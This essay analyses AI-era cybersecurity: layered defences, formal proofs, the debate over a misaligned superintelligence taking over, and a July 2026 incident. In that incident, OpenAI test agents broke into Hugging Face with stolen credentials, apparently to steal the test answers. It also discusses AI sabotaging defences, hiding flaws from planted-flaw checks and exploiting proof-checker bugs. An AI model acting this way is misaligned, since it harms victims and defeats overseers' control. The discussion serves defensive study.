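The main obstacle to adopting safer languages has been the work of rewriting old programs, and AI has greatly reduced it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines in 11 days. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person can review, so the result depends heavily on the compiler and the tests.

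The speed of the rewrite is not evidence of how few or how many flaws the new code has. A faithful translation keeps the old program's logic errors, translation mistakes add new ones, and unsafe blocks can carry over memory errors. One way to measure this would be to search both versions with the same AI. Flaws found in both would be ones the rewrite kept, and flaws found only in the Rust version would be ones it added.

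### Barriers and chains of flaws

When maintainers can't prove a program correct or rewrite it in a safer language, they can limit what an attacker gains by breaking into it. A sandbox, for example, forces the attacker to find another flaw, as in the chained attacks on Firefox.

The Cloud Security Alliance gives the chance of a break-in as

1 − ∏ over paths (1 − ∏ over layers b)

where b is the chance of getting past one layer of defence. The attacker has to get past every layer on a path, so the chances along it multiply. With three layers and a 10% chance at each, a path succeeds 0.1% of the time. If there are 100 such paths, the attacker's chance of getting through at least one of them is about 9.5%. The figures are illustrative, and the formula assumes that success at one layer or path makes no difference to the others.

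The same multiplication helps a stronger attacker. If a better AI triples the chance of getting through each layer to 30%, the chance along one path rises 27-fold, to 2.7%, and the chance of a break-in somewhere rises from 9.5% to about 94%. To get back below 9.5%, the defender would need six layers on every path instead of three, or would have to close all but three of the 100 paths. So layers that only slow an attacker down can quite suddenly stop being enough as AI improves.

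Layers also fail together when they depend on the same part. The operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox around each web page in Chrome, so code inside the sandbox can escape by exploiting a flaw in the kernel. Project Zero's *From Chrome renderer code exec to kernel* (2025) describes such a flaw in a Linux feature for passing messages between programs. Chrome never used this feature, but code inside the sandbox could reach it until Google blocked access.

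A defender can block every feature a program doesn't need without being skilled at finding flaws. If Chrome had blocked this feature from the start, attackers couldn't have used the flaw to escape its sandbox, even if they knew about it. Blocking suits a weaker defender because it removes a path altogether, whereas a scanner for suspicious messages has to recognise the attack.

Defenders can also focus their proofs on the barrier, which is usually much smaller than the programs it separates. The seL4 operating-system kernel has a machine-checked proof that its C code matches its specification. Yang and colleagues warned that a faulty compiler could undermine this proof, and seL4's developers later extended the proof to the machine code for some processors.

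DARPA tested this approach in its HACMS programme. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a flight in February 2017 by an unmanned helicopter whose software ran in compartments separated by seL4. During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. They took over some of its components but couldn't affect the helicopter's safe operation.

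The attackers in that trial had the tools of 2017. A much stronger attacker would still have to find a mistake outside the proof, for instance in the hardware or in the rules for which compartments may communicate. It could also use any permission the compromised component already had. If the camera software is allowed to send pictures to the pilot, an attacker who controls it can send false ones without breaking through any barrier.

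## Arguments about an attacker far stronger than the defender

Nobody has tested a defence against an AI far more capable than the defender's own. The lags researchers have measured are a matter of months, so predictions about a much larger gap rest on argument. Most of that argument concerns a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The developers may own other models just as capable but be unable to trust them, in which case the defender is only as strong as the best AI it can trust.

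Much of the debate responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI becomes far more capable than people, gains the trust of its makers and the US government, and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, doubted that the AI would win so easily.

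### Secure code as an end state

Buterin thinks the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence. He argues that carefully built software has fewer and fewer bugs per thousand lines, and that developers are getting better at isolating programs from one another. In his view, once anyone can use an AI that finds bugs or proves code correct, developers will run it on every change and find all the bugs before release, leaving none for a stronger attacker to find.

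This argument covers only where defence might end up. Buterin concedes that in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs. His evidence on bug rates is also thin. It is a trend line from a survey that an AI research tool compiled, and such a survey can count only the bugs somebody has found. The number of fixes in Firefox also looked stable, but it rose when Mozilla searched the code with a better model.

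*AI 2027* imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin's second argument is that if they could not write code without serious flaws, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes. That is a fair point about whether secure code is possible, but in the scenario the copies work for the attacker.

Buterin expects bugs to survive where people's intentions are hard to state exactly and in components that don't need much security. He thinks neither kind matters for systems that keep people alive. The first kind seems to affect more systems than he allows, since Cryspen's specialists misstated what a security-critical library had to do, even though its code was right.

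### Spending more and starting earlier

A defender with a slower AI can try to compensate with more effort. In the search models, an attacker a million times faster than the defender finds about 200 flaws that the defender missed, if both put in equal effort and the program has ten flaws for each doubling of difficulty. To bring that number below one, the defender would have to put in about 14 million times the attacker's effort.

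Reducing the amount of code that has to be secure works much better. Suppose security depends on one small component with a thousandth as many flaws at each level of difficulty. The same attacker then expects to find 0.2 flaws, and making the attacker another thousand times faster adds only 0.1. This is a good argument for Buterin's emphasis on isolation. But the calculation assumes the attacker is only faster, and even a small component can contain a flaw that the defender would never find.

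Defenders can also start earlier. Each generation of trusted AI can search important code before the next generation exists, so a new attacker can find only the flaws that every earlier generation missed. This helps less when the next model is much stronger. In Firefox, Claude Mythos Preview found 180 high-severity flaws within weeks of the search by Claude Opus 4.6.

### Whether six months is a small gap

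Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose (Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). The stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed, or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed fine because a takeover and building physical defences would both take years.

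Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI would be improving, because the same lag in months can mean a small or large gap in ability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's stays the same. If the growth rate rises, a small lead widens, and a sudden leap could let the leader get far ahead before anyone else makes the same discovery.

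The table below shows the difference, using the earlier formula for the ratio, 2^(L/T). The first row uses AISI's estimated doubling time, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Doubling time | Ratio with a three-month lag | Ratio with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One month | 8 | 64 |
| Half a month | 64 | 4,096 |

Extra effort could partly make up for a six-month gap at the measured pace, but the evidence from 2026 is little help in predicting what would happen at the fastest pace in the table.

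Davidson's point applies better to air filters and sensors, the subject of the exchange, than to software, because an attack on code needs no factories and users install patches slowly regardless of the AI. But breaking into computers is only part of taking over the world, and a slow takeover would give people time to disconnect and repair machines. Kokotajlo also treats hacking as only part of a takeover, but counts this against the defender, because France would still have to face a much larger army of robots and drones even if its networks withstood superintelligent hacking.

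### Attacks the defender has no concept of

Abram Demski objected to Buterin's method, which is to take biological weapons, hacking and persuasion in turn and argue that none is certain to work. Demski thinks a superintelligence would probably choose a better plan than any that people can list.

A defender that relies on searching can't look for a kind of flaw it has never conceived of. A proof protects better because it rules out a result regardless of the attacker's method, so an unfamiliar attack would have to exploit something the proof leaves out, such as the behaviour of the processor. Buterin therefore wants hardware that outsiders can check, and he mentions IRIS, a project working on this.

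So far, stronger models have mostly found more mistakes of familiar kinds in Firefox, not new kinds. In cryptography, they have found attacks on HAWK and on structured lattices that experts had missed, which is closer to what Demski fears. This suggests that the worry is more serious where security depends on a problem being hard than where a proof rules out the flaw, though all of these models were months rather than decades ahead of their predecessors.

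Thane Ruthenis expects that if people asked a superintelligence for tools with mathematical guarantees, it would design them to exploit bugs in the proof checker or to make people misunderstand what the tools do. He was writing about bargains with such an AI, but the same applies to proofs about software. The single Lean proof that could exploit flaws in two independent checkers gives some support to his worry about checker bugs.

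A defender can avoid most of that danger by accepting proofs only from an AI it trusts, but it is then limited to the proofs this weaker AI can find. His second worry is harder to address, because every checker will accept a valid proof even if people have misread the specification.

### When the stronger AI supplies the defence

In the scenario, the misaligned AIs also build the world's defences. Demski points out that they could fail to produce any defensive technology that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version of it.

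Davidson thought people might catch them by asking the AI for the 50 most promising defences and human experts for their own 50. A company could then treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a sign of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such an omission meant. He compared the situation to that of OpenAI, whose critics can always name reforms the company has not made but can't agree that this proves bad intent. Lukas Finnveden replied that a company's staff would have much more influence over their AI if they all insisted. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had imagined leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior employees who did not.

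Searching for flaws is easier to supervise than most research because a defender can check what the AI reports. If an untrusted AI supplies a proof of vulnerability, the defender can run it and see the crash. It is harder to tell whether the AI has withheld other flaws. The defender could plant flaws to see whether the AI reports them, or compare its list with a trusted model's. These checks can reveal that an AI is withholding easy flaws, but not that it has withheld a flaw only it can find. An AI that recognises the planted flaws could also report those and hide the rest.

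### One success and many targets

An attacker who wants to steal a file or find any machine it can use needs only one success. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes this as the "many-to-one" problem. But an attacker who wants to disable every country's defences at once has to succeed against all of them.

Suppose an attacker has to break into 20 separately built systems and has a 90% chance with each, which gives it about a 12% chance of breaking into all of them. But if all 20 depend on the same flawed component, that chance may be close to 90%. Using different software in different places could therefore matter as much as improving any one program.

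Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, since it could lose that position if an attack failed. He makes this point about biological weapons, but it applies to hacking too, provided people would notice the failure and respond. This deterrent gives no protection against an attack that the AI can deny or repeat.

Old software makes it harder to reach the secure end state. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the same discussion that society doesn't usually build defences in advance, even when it could. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. The old PHP versions still in use without a fix support his point. Buterin could answer that only critical systems need to be secure, but their owners would have to know what those systems depend on. The owners of the hacked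 firewalls may not have known this about their own systems.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that defenders might fail even with the help of a powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. This is because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the AGI enough to let it act, and its resources may be limited. Byrnes thinks better cybersecurity is unlikely to solve these problems. His alternatives are extreme: using force to stop anyone from building AGI, letting friendly AGIs defend the world without accepting human correction, or building a defence system on a massive scale.

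The argument about trust is the most relevant to code. Finding and repairing flaws at an attacker's speed may require letting an AI change important systems before anyone reviews the changes. But Byrnes is asking how to defend the whole world, so his conclusion could be right even if some software were perfectly secure.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to prevent the contest. On the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any country that understood the danger would want to join a treaty banning superintelligence and help enforce it (*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*). Buterin also favours slowing down, but unlike them, he thinks people can improve the defenders' chances, mainly by keeping any one AI from getting far ahead.

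### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. The agents used previously unknown flaws and stolen credentials. According to OpenAI (2026), they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never intended to release.

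The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July, after about two and a half days (Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first noticed the intrusion through an AI that sorts security alerts and connects related ones. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several monitoring tools had raised alerts that nobody put together while the attack was running. Hugging Face has since arranged for a serious alert to reach a person within minutes, any day of the week.

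By 16 July Hugging Face had closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it did all this before anyone there knew whose agents they were. OpenAI's security team had separately noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the team got in touch.

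Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. noze names these models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually have taken days.

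A weaker AI therefore did useful work against a stronger one. AISI's tests had put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models that were themselves older than the ones it was investigating. But GLM-5.2 was reading the record of an attack, which is much easier than finding the unknown flaws beforehand. It also depended on having that record, and a more careful attacker might have left much less to read. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that its staff had retrieved some of the agents' own logs.

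The damage was small, partly because of the agents' goals. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to relate to the test, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. An AI trying to cause harm could have done a great deal of damage in two and a half days. The incident is better evidence that a defender can recover from a stronger attacker than that it can keep one out.

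Refusals like these can also make a defender weaker. Hugging Face could pay for better models than GLM-5.2, but it couldn't use them when it needed them most. It now advises other defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme that gives trusted defenders wider access.

Perfect code would not have blocked every way in. The agents used stolen credentials, which let an intruder in even when the software works as intended, and an attacker can also deceive people who have legitimate access. In AISI's security tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions, including attempts to create fake online identities (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). Buterin proposes countering persuasion by giving each person a loyal AI only slightly weaker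 than the persuader. Kokotajlo replies that in the scenario nobody has an AI that is both strong enough and trustworthy.

### Unreleased models and the true lag

The research prototype in the Hugging Face incident was stronger than anything OpenAI had released, which was not unusual. In August, Anthropic described an internal "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model. Its staff used Model 2 heavily, but the company had no plans to release it (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). The improvement from Mythos to Model 2 was smaller than the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

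By November the difference seems to have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

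The published lags don't include this difference, because AISI and Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed models that outsiders could test. Any lead that a company's best internal model has over those closed models adds to the lag of a defender using an open-weight model. If that lead were six months, a figure chosen only for illustration, a lag of four to seven months would become ten to 13. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the ratio of task lengths would then rise from 1.8–2.8 to 4.4–6.8.

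Nobody outside the companies knows h, and the companies may not know it well either. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

The lead that unreleased models have over released ones makes no difference for most attacks, because ordinary criminals can't use the unreleased models either. It matters if someone steals such a model or if the model itself is the attacker, as happened in July. A company would then be defending itself with whichever of its models it still trusted. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

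Early access narrows this gap only for defenders the developer selects. OpenAI first limited Astra's most powerful security abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). It also offered GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026).

Buterin thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, so he wants capable AI to spread. Kokotajlo agrees that hostility to open models becomes riskier if Buterin is right. But wider release would also help ordinary attackers. A defender worried mainly about criminals therefore has reason to want releases restricted, while one worried about a misaligned AI inside a laboratory has reason to want strong, trustworthy models outside it.
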